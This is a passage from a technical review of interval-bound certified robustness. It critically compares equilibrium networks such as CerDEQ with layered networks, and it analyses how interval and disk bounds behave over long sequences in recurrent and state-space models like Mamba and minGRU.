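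An equilibrium layer might avoid this trade-off, because it doesn't get its capacity from a stack of layers and its box converges. Li, Wang and Lin plotted the size of the output box relative to the input box after each layer of a plain convolutional network and after each iteration of CerDEQ. The convolutional network's boxes grew explosively, while the size of CerDEQ's levelled off.

But another layer gives a convolutional network more weights and lets it compute new functions, whereas another iteration only brings CerDEQ's solver closer to the same equilibrium. The plot therefore shows that CerDEQ's bounds converge, but not that CerDEQ has the capacity of a deep network.

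Layered networks can also avoid starting with exploding boxes by using the initialisation that Shi and colleagues designed. CerDEQ's boxes do grow, because each equilibrium layer can widen the box it receives. When Li, Wang and Lin compared two initialisations for CerDEQ, the final boxes were 45 to 85 times as wide as the input boxes after each of the first five epochs.

The evidence that depth hurts layered networks is also mixed. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the wide residual network's certified error was only 0.33 points higher than the seven-layer convolutional network's after 160 epochs, and 0.10 points lower after 70. ResNeXt did clearly worse in both cases.

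Mao and colleagues' tightness measurements showed that IBP training removes nearly all the looseness in layered networks' bounds at this radius. These networks are limited by the accuracy they lose to restrictions on their weights. An equilibrium network has an advantage only if its own restrictions reduce accuracy less, which box growth does not measure.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

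Li, Wang and Lin chose the number of channels in CerDEQ so that it had as many trainable parameters as the seven-layer convolutional network. Each cell below gives the clean error followed by the certified error. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over repeated runs.

| Dataset, ε and CerDEQ's epochs | Seven-layer CNN | Wide residual network | ResNeXt | CerDEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 70 | 56.64% / 68.81% | 56.74% / 68.79% | 59.33% / 70.62% | 53.43% / 67.21% |
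| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 200 | 51.72% / 65.58% | 51.95% / 65.91% | 53.68% / 66.91% | 50.34% / 64.98% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, 80 | 74.29% / 82.36% | 74.59% / 82.75% | 78.91% / 85.78% | 73.51% / 82.16% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 8/255, 80 | 89.69% / 95.44% | – | – | 87.98% / 94.45% |

CerDEQ has the lowest errors in every row. With the longer schedule on CIFAR-10, its certified error is 0.60 points below the convolutional network's. The standard deviations over five runs are 0.26 and 0.24 points, so the difference is more than three times its standard error and probably isn't due to chance variation between runs.

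IBP-MonDEQ did not have this advantage. Li, Wang and Lin report a certified error of 66.87% after 280 epochs, 1.3 percentage points higher than the convolutional network's and about the same as ResNeXt's. This is consistent with Wei and Kolter's more modest claim.

In the 200-epoch comparison, all six averages for the layered networks match, to the second decimal, those that Shi and colleagues had published for 160 epochs. Li, Wang and Lin therefore seem to have copied these results and compared them with a network trained for 25% longer. CerDEQ's loss also gave a 20% weight to the clean loss, which can improve IBP training but which Shi and colleagues left out.

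One comparison in the CerDEQ paper avoids the mismatch. Li, Wang and Lin trained their own seven-layer convolutional network for 200 epochs with CerDEQ's settings, and its certified error was 66.75%, compared with 64.72% for CerDEQ's best run. But the settings probably didn't suit this network, because it did worse than Shi and colleagues' version despite training for longer. Li, Wang and Lin tried different weights for the clean loss and the penalties when training CerDEQ, and intermediate values gave the best certified accuracy. They report no such search for the convolutional network.

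On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, CerDEQ's lead in certified error is only 0.20 points, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs. At 8/255, CerDEQ's certified accuracy was 5.55%, compared with 4.56% for the convolutional network. Li, Wang and Lin describe this difference of about one percentage point as an improvement of nearly 20%, which is a relative figure. CerDEQ still misclassified 88% of the unperturbed images. A network of ℓ∞-distance units, the kind that SortNet uses, had a slightly higher certified accuracy of 5.78%.

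### The cost of an epoch

CerDEQ also takes longer per epoch. On Tiny ImageNet, its slowest epoch took 877 seconds, compared with 450 for the wide residual network and 650 for ResNeXt when both used Shi and colleagues' method. Li, Wang and Lin attribute the extra time to solving for the equilibrium and making the weights orthogonal. They don't report a time for the seven-layer convolutional network, CerDEQ's closest competitor.

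This matters because longer training helps all of these networks. Going from 70 to 160 epochs lowered the convolutional network's certified error on CIFAR-10 by 3.2 points, much more than CerDEQ's lead at either schedule. If CerDEQ's epochs took about 1.95 times as long as the wide residual network's on CIFAR-10 too, 70 epochs of CerDEQ would take as long as 136 epochs of the wide residual network. CerDEQ had a certified error of 67.21% after 70 epochs, while the wide residual network reached 65.91% after 160. Given equal computing time, the layered network might well have the lower certified error.

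The memory that equilibrium networks save in training could be worth some extra time, but the CerDEQ experiments include no measurements of memory.

### Layered networks have caught up

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, improved the seven-layer convolutional network's results by retuning plain IBP training. Its certified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 64.72%, the same as in CerDEQ's best run, but its clean error was higher, at 51.49% against 49.97%. Kaulen and colleagues then found settings for plain IBP that gave a clean error of 49.02% and a certified error of 64.65%, both slightly better than CerDEQ's best.

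Both of these later results come from a complete verifier, whereas Li, Wang and Lin used interval bounds. In Gowal and colleagues' experiment at this radius, switching to a complete verifier lowered an IBP network's certified error by about half a percentage point. Allowing for a difference of that size, the tuned convolutional network and CerDEQ have roughly the same certified error.

Layered networks trained with newer losses outperform the equilibrium network CerDEQ. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the MTL-IBP network in CTBench had a certified error of 64.59%, almost the same as CerDEQ's, but its clean error was 45.72%, more than four points lower. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, MTL-IBP's clean and certified errors were both more than nine points lower than CerDEQ's, and even plain IBP's certified error was about two points lower than CerDEQ's.

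These comparisons are between whole training pipelines, so they don't isolate the effect of architecture. The CerDEQ paper used neither MTL-IBP's loss nor a complete verifier, both of which help most at small radii. The results still show that choosing an equilibrium network in 2022 gained far less than later improvements in training and verification.

### Does the equilibrium or the orthogonal matrix help?

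CerDEQ differs from a convolutional network mainly in that it has feedback and its feedback matrix is orthogonal up to a scale. To test the effect of orthogonality, Li, Wang and Lin trained equilibrium networks that used other ways of keeping the weights small enough for the boxes to converge. All the networks below trained for 70 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Clean error | Certified error |
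|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium network, weight normalisation | 56.34% | 69.84% |
| Equilibrium network, spectral normalisation | 57.43% | 68.66% |
| CerDEQ, orthogonal weights | 53.43% | 67.21% |
| Seven-layer CNN | 56.64% | 68.81% |

Without orthogonal weights, the equilibrium networks perform about as well as the convolutional network or worse. With spectral normalisation, the certified error is 0.15 points lower than the convolutional network's, but the clean error is 0.79 points higher. Orthogonal weights lower the certified error by another 1.45 points, so an equilibrium equation alone is not enough to produce CerDEQ's lead.

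When Li, Wang and Lin also made the weights of the seven-layer convolutional network orthogonal, its certified error rose from 66.75% to 71.66%. They conclude that orthogonality itself is harmful, and that the equilibrium architecture must be superior because CerDEQ does better despite its orthogonal weights.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because orthogonality restricts different matrices in the two networks. CerDEQ applies it only to W, the feedback matrix, and leaves U, which extracts features from the input, unrestricted. A convolutional network has no feedback, so the restriction falls on the matrices that extract its features. Orthogonality may do little harm in CerDEQ simply because of where it is applied.

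The figures for the orthogonal convolutional network also look wrong. Its clean error is 69.59%, but its error under a PGD attack is 66.2%. An attack should not make a network more accurate, so the paper contains either a misprint or an evaluation error.

CerDEQ's feedback is so weak that it may contribute very little. As calculated earlier, the first iterate of a fully connected CerDEQ layer with 700 units is within 4% of the equilibrium. In a convolutional layer with m input and m output channels, the scaling limits the norm of the feedback to 1/√m, which is 1/8 for 64 channels. CerDEQ therefore computes nearly the same function as a network with a few ordinary layers, and its good results may come from having fewer layers than the convolutional network.

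A simple control would set W to zero, which turns each equilibrium layer into an ordinary one, and add channels to restore the original number of parameters. If the certified error stayed near 65%, the feedback would be unnecessary. Li, Wang and Lin do not report this experiment.

Smaller training choices also affect CerDEQ's results. Computing the backward pass with Anderson acceleration instead of the approximate gradient lowered its clean error by 0.59 points and raised its certified error by 0.32. Adding a penalty on how strongly the layer responds to changes in its own state lowered the clean error by 0.38 points and raised the certified error by 0.10. Training details can produce differences of this size, so a lead of 0.60 points is weak evidence that equilibrium networks in general certify better than layered ones.

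### The experiment on MNIST

Davydov and colleagues trained equilibrium networks with their mixed monotone bounds and layered networks with IBP. The two bounds are identical for a layered network, so both architectures were trained with the best version of the method. The equilibrium networks had 100 units and 89,710 parameters. The layered networks had 93,200 parameters and five hidden layers of 100, 75, 50, 40 and 25 units.

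Every network trained for 40 epochs, the first ten with the ordinary loss. Over the next ten, ε rose to 0.1 and the weight on the certified loss to 0.75, and both then stayed constant. At ε = 0.1, the equilibrium networks averaged 83.13% certified accuracy over five runs, compared with 79.26% for the layered networks.

This lead of 3.9 points is much larger than CerDEQ's on CIFAR-10. The bounds on the equilibrium networks were fairly tight. The networks classified 85.84% of the images correctly under a PGD attack, so a better verifier could raise their certified accuracy by at most 2.7 points. Equilibrium networks trained without the certified loss classified only 8.04% of the attacked images correctly.

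However, the layered baseline was a poor choice for IBP. It is deep for its size and narrows to 25 units, while the earlier results on width suggest that IBP-trained networks benefit from wide layers. About 84% of its parameters are in the first weight matrix, so the four later hidden layers add little capacity but give the boxes many chances to widen.

A network with one hidden layer would be a more natural comparison, because the equilibrium network reduces to one when W is zero. With 113 hidden units, it would have almost the same number of parameters as the equilibrium network. Without that baseline, the experiment can't separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of avoiding a deep, narrow network.

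Both architectures were also far from the best results on this task. CTBench's convolutional network with plain IBP certified 98.26% of MNIST test images at the same radius. An advantage among small fully connected networks may not carry over to networks that certify this well.

### No replication since 2022

Nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments or a larger comparison since 2022. The main comparisons in CTBench and in Kaulen and colleagues' benchmark use the seven-layer convolutional network and include no equilibrium networks. When Xie and Alanwar reviewed interval certificates for equilibrium networks in November 2026, they cited only the works from 2021 and 2022. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks*, from September 2026, gives guarantees about finding the equilibrium and fitting the training data, but not about robustness to changed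 inputs.

Gao and colleagues returned to certifying equilibrium networks in 2024, but with randomized smoothing instead of IBP. Smoothing certifies a different kind of robustness, so their results don't show whether equilibrium networks do better than layered networks with IBP.

Research on attacks does not clearly support an advantage for equilibrium networks either. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang et al., 2022) found adversarially trained equilibrium networks competitive with layered networks of similar size on CIFAR-10. Later work by Yang, Li and colleagues, *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, describes the results of such training, including those in the 2022 paper, as worse than those of layered networks.

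Yang et al. also warn that standard attacks can overestimate how robust an equilibrium network is. The solver finds the equilibrium in one way and the backward pass computes gradients in another, so an attack may follow misleading gradients. CerDEQ's 62.1% error under PGD may therefore be too low, but its certified error is unaffected because it doesn't depend on an attack.

### What a fair comparison would need

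A fair comparison would give both architectures the same loss, computing time and number of tuning trials. Researchers would choose settings on validation images and repeat the final training with several seeds. They would also compare whole Pareto fronts of clean and certified error, since CerDEQ's lead was larger in clean error than in certified error.

The layered networks in the comparison should include shallow, wide ones and a version of each equilibrium network with W set to zero. Varying the feedback strength between zero and its full value would show whether feedback helps. The equilibrium networks should include CerDEQ-sized ones trained with mixed monotone bounds, which nobody has tested on colour images. These bounds allow strong negative feedback from a unit to itself, so they might permit equilibrium networks that differ more from ordinary layers.

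Choosing a verifier is harder, because using the best one available for each architecture would favour layered networks for reasons unrelated to training. Complete verifiers such as α,β-CROWN now handle the seven-layer convolutional network, while tests of Craft, the zonotope verifier for monDEQs, went no higher than 800 units. Reporting interval bounds and accuracy under a suitable attack for both architectures would at least show how much a better verifier could improve the certified results.

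None of these experiments trained an equilibrium network on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, so small radii still need a separate test. The best layered networks at this radius have loose boxes and lightly restricted weights, whereas the usual convergence condition for an equilibrium network restricts |W| equally at every radius. SABR and MTL-IBP need only an attack and a box, so they could in principle train equilibrium networks too, but every step of the attack would require solving for a new equilibrium.

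## Can interval bounds hold for a sequence of any length?

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and keeps what it has read in a state vector h. A simple version computes

h_t = σ(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b),

where x_t is the vector for token t. An equilibrium layer repeats the same step, with depth in place of time, so interval bounds raise the same question here: do the boxes settle at a finite size, or do they keep growing? The problem is harder in two ways. An equilibrium layer uses the same input x at every step, but an attacker can change each token of a text separately. A recurrent network may also have to answer after any number of tokens, so bounds on the limit alone are not enough.

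### Word substitutions

The first uses of IBP on text, in 2019, certified inputs of a given length. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace every word of a film review with a similar one, which gave the median review about 10³¹ variants. For each position, they drew the smallest box around the vectors of the allowed words and propagated these boxes through the network. After IBP training, they certified 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews with a convolutional network and 63.0% with an LSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose gates control how much of the state it keeps. They suggest that the long chain of steps in a recurrent network makes loose bounds even looser.

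Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allowed only a few synonyms or typos per text. On one task with up to three typos, an adversarially trained network had 74.9% accuracy under attack, but only 25.8% when they checked every combination of typos. The IBP-trained network had 73.1% on both measures. Huang and colleagues used shallow networks and left recurrent ones to future work. Depth was still an obstacle in 2022, when *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reported that IBP produced no certificate for BERT, a much deeper language model.

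Later verifiers for recurrent networks usually unroll the network over the whole text, so they need more computation for longer texts. IBP computes each step from only the current box and the next token, so it can run on text of any length. Xie and Alanwar investigated when IBP's bounds stay useful.

### The limit for one channel

They start with networks such as Mamba and minGRU, whose state consists of separate numbers, called channels. Each channel repeats the update

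h ← ah + u.

The decay a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state the channel keeps, and u is what the current token adds. Both depend on the text, so IBP first bounds them. Let a lie between a_lo and a_hi, with centre a_c and radius a_r, and let u have centre u_c and radius u_r. If the state's interval has centre c and radius r, the new centre is c′ = a_c·c + u_c. Any possible new state differs from it by

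(ah + u) − c′ = (a − a_c)c + a(h − c) + (u − u_c).

The three terms on the right have absolute values of at most a_r|c|, a_hi·r and u_r. The new radius is therefore

r′ = a_hi·r + a_r|c| + u_r.

Suppose the bounds on a and u are the same at every step. If a_hi is below 1, the centre and radius converge, and setting c′ = c and r′ = r gives their limits:

c* = u_c/(1 − a_c), r* = (a_r|c*| + u_r)/(1 − a_hi).

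For example, if a lies in [0.4, 0.6] and u in [0.9, 1.1], then c* = 2 and r* = 0.75, so the interval converges to [1.25, 2.75]. The true limiting range is [0.9/0.6, 1.1/0.4] = [1.5, 2.75]. Propagating the endpoints instead of the centre and radius gives this range exactly. For small perturbations, the difference between the two methods is negligible.

### Mamba and minGRU: no extra loss over time

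Because the decay is never negative, a larger old state always gives a larger new state, so each new bound depends only on the old bound on the same side. Xie and Alanwar prove that, once IBP has bounded a and u at each step, propagating the endpoints gives the exact range of h after any number of tokens. In the terms used for equilibrium networks, the matrix of decays equals its own absolute value, so IBP loses no precision by ignoring cancellation.

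The bounds on a and u can still be loose. In minGRU the update has the form h ← (1 − z)h + zg, so a = 1 − z and u = zg depend on the same z. If h and g both equal 1, the state stays at 1 whatever z is. But IBP treats a and u as independent, so if z can lie anywhere in [0.4, 0.6], the interval for h settles at [0.67, 1.5], which is finite but too wide.

Measurements on trained networks are consistent with this. Xie and Alanwar compared how much IBP lowers its bound on the margin for a tiny perturbation with how much the true margin can change. In ordinarily trained networks with non-negative decays, IBP overestimated the change by a factor of 508 to 178,000. As the text before the document grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens, each network's median factor rose only slightly or fell, ending at 0.69 to 1.06 times its starting value. In networks with certified training, the factor was only about 2.

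### Rotating states: boxes and disks

In other state-space models, each channel is a complex number that the network multiplies by a fixed complex number λ at every step. This scales the state by |λ| and rotates it by an angle θ. IBP bounds the real and imaginary parts separately, which gives a box in the plane, so the wrapping effect returns. Each step multiplies the box's width by |λ|(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which can exceed 1 even when |λ| is below 1.

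The rotation that made an equilibrium layer's boxes diverge shows this for a sequence. Let

h_t = W h_{t−1} + (x_t/2, x_t/2), with W = 0.6 · [[1, 1], [−1, 1]],

start from h₀ = 0, and let each x_t lie in [−ε, ε]. W shortens every vector to 0.6√2, or about 85%, of its length, and each token adds a vector of length at most ε/√2. The state's length therefore never exceeds

(ε/√2)/(1 − 0.6√2) ≈ 4.7ε.

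The IBP box grows just as it did for the equilibrium layer, to a radius of 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1) after t tokens.

A disk avoids this growth because rotation doesn't change its shape or size. Its radius ρ follows ρ′ = 0.85ρ + 0.71ε, which converges. The table gives the largest possible absolute value of the first coordinate and the two bounds on it, as multiples of ε.

| Tokens read | True maximum | Disk | IBP box |
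|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.72 | 2.61 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 2.51 | 3.76 | 12.98 |
| 20 | 2.92 | 4.49 | 93.34 |
| Limit | 3.03 | 4.67 | infinite |

The true limit is larger than the 0.96ε found for the equilibrium layer because, in a sequence, the attacker can choose the sign of each token's perturbation so that all the effects add up. In the equilibrium layer, the same perturbation entered at every step, and its rotated copies partly cancelled each other.

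The disk is too large because changing one token moves the state along a line segment, which the method encloses in a disk. The final radius is the sum of the half-lengths of all these segments. In a given direction, a segment extends only |cos φ| times its half-length, where φ is the angle between the segment and that direction. The average of |cos φ| over all directions is 2/π, so in some direction the true states reach at least 2/π of the disk's radius. The disk's radius is therefore at most π/2 (about 1.57) times the distance from its centre to the farthest true state, however long the text is. In the example, the ratio approaches 1.43.

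This guarantee applies only to the farthest state, so a disk can still be very loose in a particular direction. It also requires a fixed λ. If λ depends on the input, as the decay does in Mamba, IBP has to allow for a set of rotations, and Xie and Alanwar prove that no constant factor holds for all such networks.

In tests on two trained networks with complex states, boxes overestimated the change in margin by a factor of about 10⁶⁵ even with no text before the document, and their bounds usually overflowed with 1,024 tokens before it. Disks overestimated the change by a factor of 5,200 to 6,200 at every length tested.

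### Gated cells

In an LSTM or a GRU (a similar gated network), the old state also affects the gates, and a matrix mixes the units. Xie and Alanwar construct a two-unit LSTM with constant gates that applies the rotation W inside a tanh. The network contracts, so small input changes cause only proportionally small changes in the state. The tanh stops the box from growing forever, but for every ε above 0 its width settles at 0.943 or more, out of a possible range of 2 for each unit. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the states they sampled varied by about 4 × 10⁻⁸, while the box reached half its final width after 90 tokens.

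The same happened in trained LSTMs and GRUs. In one test, Xie and Alanwar perturbed a single token and measured the largest radius that IBP could certify. Moving the token back by 16 positions cut the median radius to about 1/8,000 of its original value or less, and from 128 positions back IBP certified nothing, even though the networks themselves typically contracted on the same texts. CROWN, which uses linear bounds, kept at least a tenth of its original radius at 64 positions on every document tested, but computing one bound took almost three minutes.

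### What "unbounded" covers

For networks with non-negative decays, Xie and Alanwar derive certificates that allow text of unlimited length before the document. The cost of computing them does not depend on that length. They offer three kinds of guarantee:

- **An endlessly repeated passage.** The attacker can perturb each copy differently. The certificate uses the limits c* and r*, computed for the whole passage instead of one token. It is an interval fixed point, like those of equilibrium networks.
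- **Any number of copies of a passage,** including none.
- **Any sequence of tokens from a chosen set,** in any order and of any length. The method puts one box around the vectors of all these tokens.

The certificate for endless repetition does not guarantee a correct answer after a finite number of copies. Suppose a channel has a = 0.5 and u in [0.9, 1.1], and the answer is correct exactly when h is above 1.45. In the limit h lies in [1.8, 2.2], so the answer is certified. But if h starts at 0 and the network receives u = 0.9 twice, h reaches only 1.35 and the answer is wrong.

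To cover any number of copies, the method has to enclose the whole path from the starting state to the limit. For one channel with a repeated token, the centre after k copies is (1 − a_c^k)c*, which lies between 0 and c*. This path stays long even when ε is almost 0. On ordinarily trained networks at ε = 10⁻⁸, the certificate for endless repetition succeeded on 84% to 93.5% of documents, while the certificate for any number of copies succeeded on at most 0.5%.

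None of these certificates covers arbitrary text before the document, or words inserted into or deleted from it. As more text follows a document, the document's effect on these networks' outputs fades, so the outputs for two different documents become almost the same. Xie and Alanwar prove that if two documents have different labels, no method that covers all lengths of later text with a single box per document can certify both.

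### Training for long texts

IBP training on short texts can miss sensitivity that appears only in long ones. In Mamba and minGRU, a channel whose state decays slowly also takes in new information slowly, because u is roughly proportional to 1 − a. Suppose a = 0.99999 and the channel's limiting radius is 1. After 512 tokens, its radius is only 1 − a⁵¹² ≈ 0.005. Training on texts of that length can therefore lower the certified loss by slowing the channel down, without reducing its limiting radius.

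Xie and Alanwar saw this effect when they trained small networks on film reviews of up to 512 tokens, with word substitutions similar to those of Jia and colleagues. With no text before the review, IBP certified an average of 47.6% of reviews for Mamba and 52.3% for minGRU. When an endlessly repeated passage came before the review, these averages fell to 3.8% and 1.5%. For a third type of network, in which u does not shrink as the channel slows, the average fell only from 42.5% to 39.8%.

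A second study raised ε more gently, added the certificate for any number of copies to the training loss, and limited each channel's memory to about 512 tokens. MinGRU then reached 83.7% clean accuracy and 72.2% certified accuracy for any number of copies, 2.8 points below its certified accuracy with no added text. Mamba kept 99% of its certificates, but its clean accuracy fell below 78% on two of three training runs. With the gentler schedule alone, Mamba kept 78.5% of its certificates under endless repetition, so the first study's schedule had caused part of the loss.

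minGRU's result is less impressive than it sounds because the networks have a short memory. With memory limited to 512 tokens, copies of the review after the first change little, and certified accuracy for a single copy was 73.8%. After 4,096 neutral tokens, the networks kept no detectable information about the review. On a separate task that required memory, the certificates held without a large loss of memory only when the limit was twice the span the task needed.

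The guarantee for a set of tokens was useful mainly when the set contained a single token. With one neutral token repeated any number of times, the second study's Mamba networks kept the same prediction under all allowed substitutions on 85.5% of reviews, and its minGRU networks did so on 75.7%. Xie and Alanwar could not certify any reviews with sets of 8 or 64 tokens. All these networks had two layers and a width of 64, and none was pretrained, so the results don't show whether the certificates would work for large language models.
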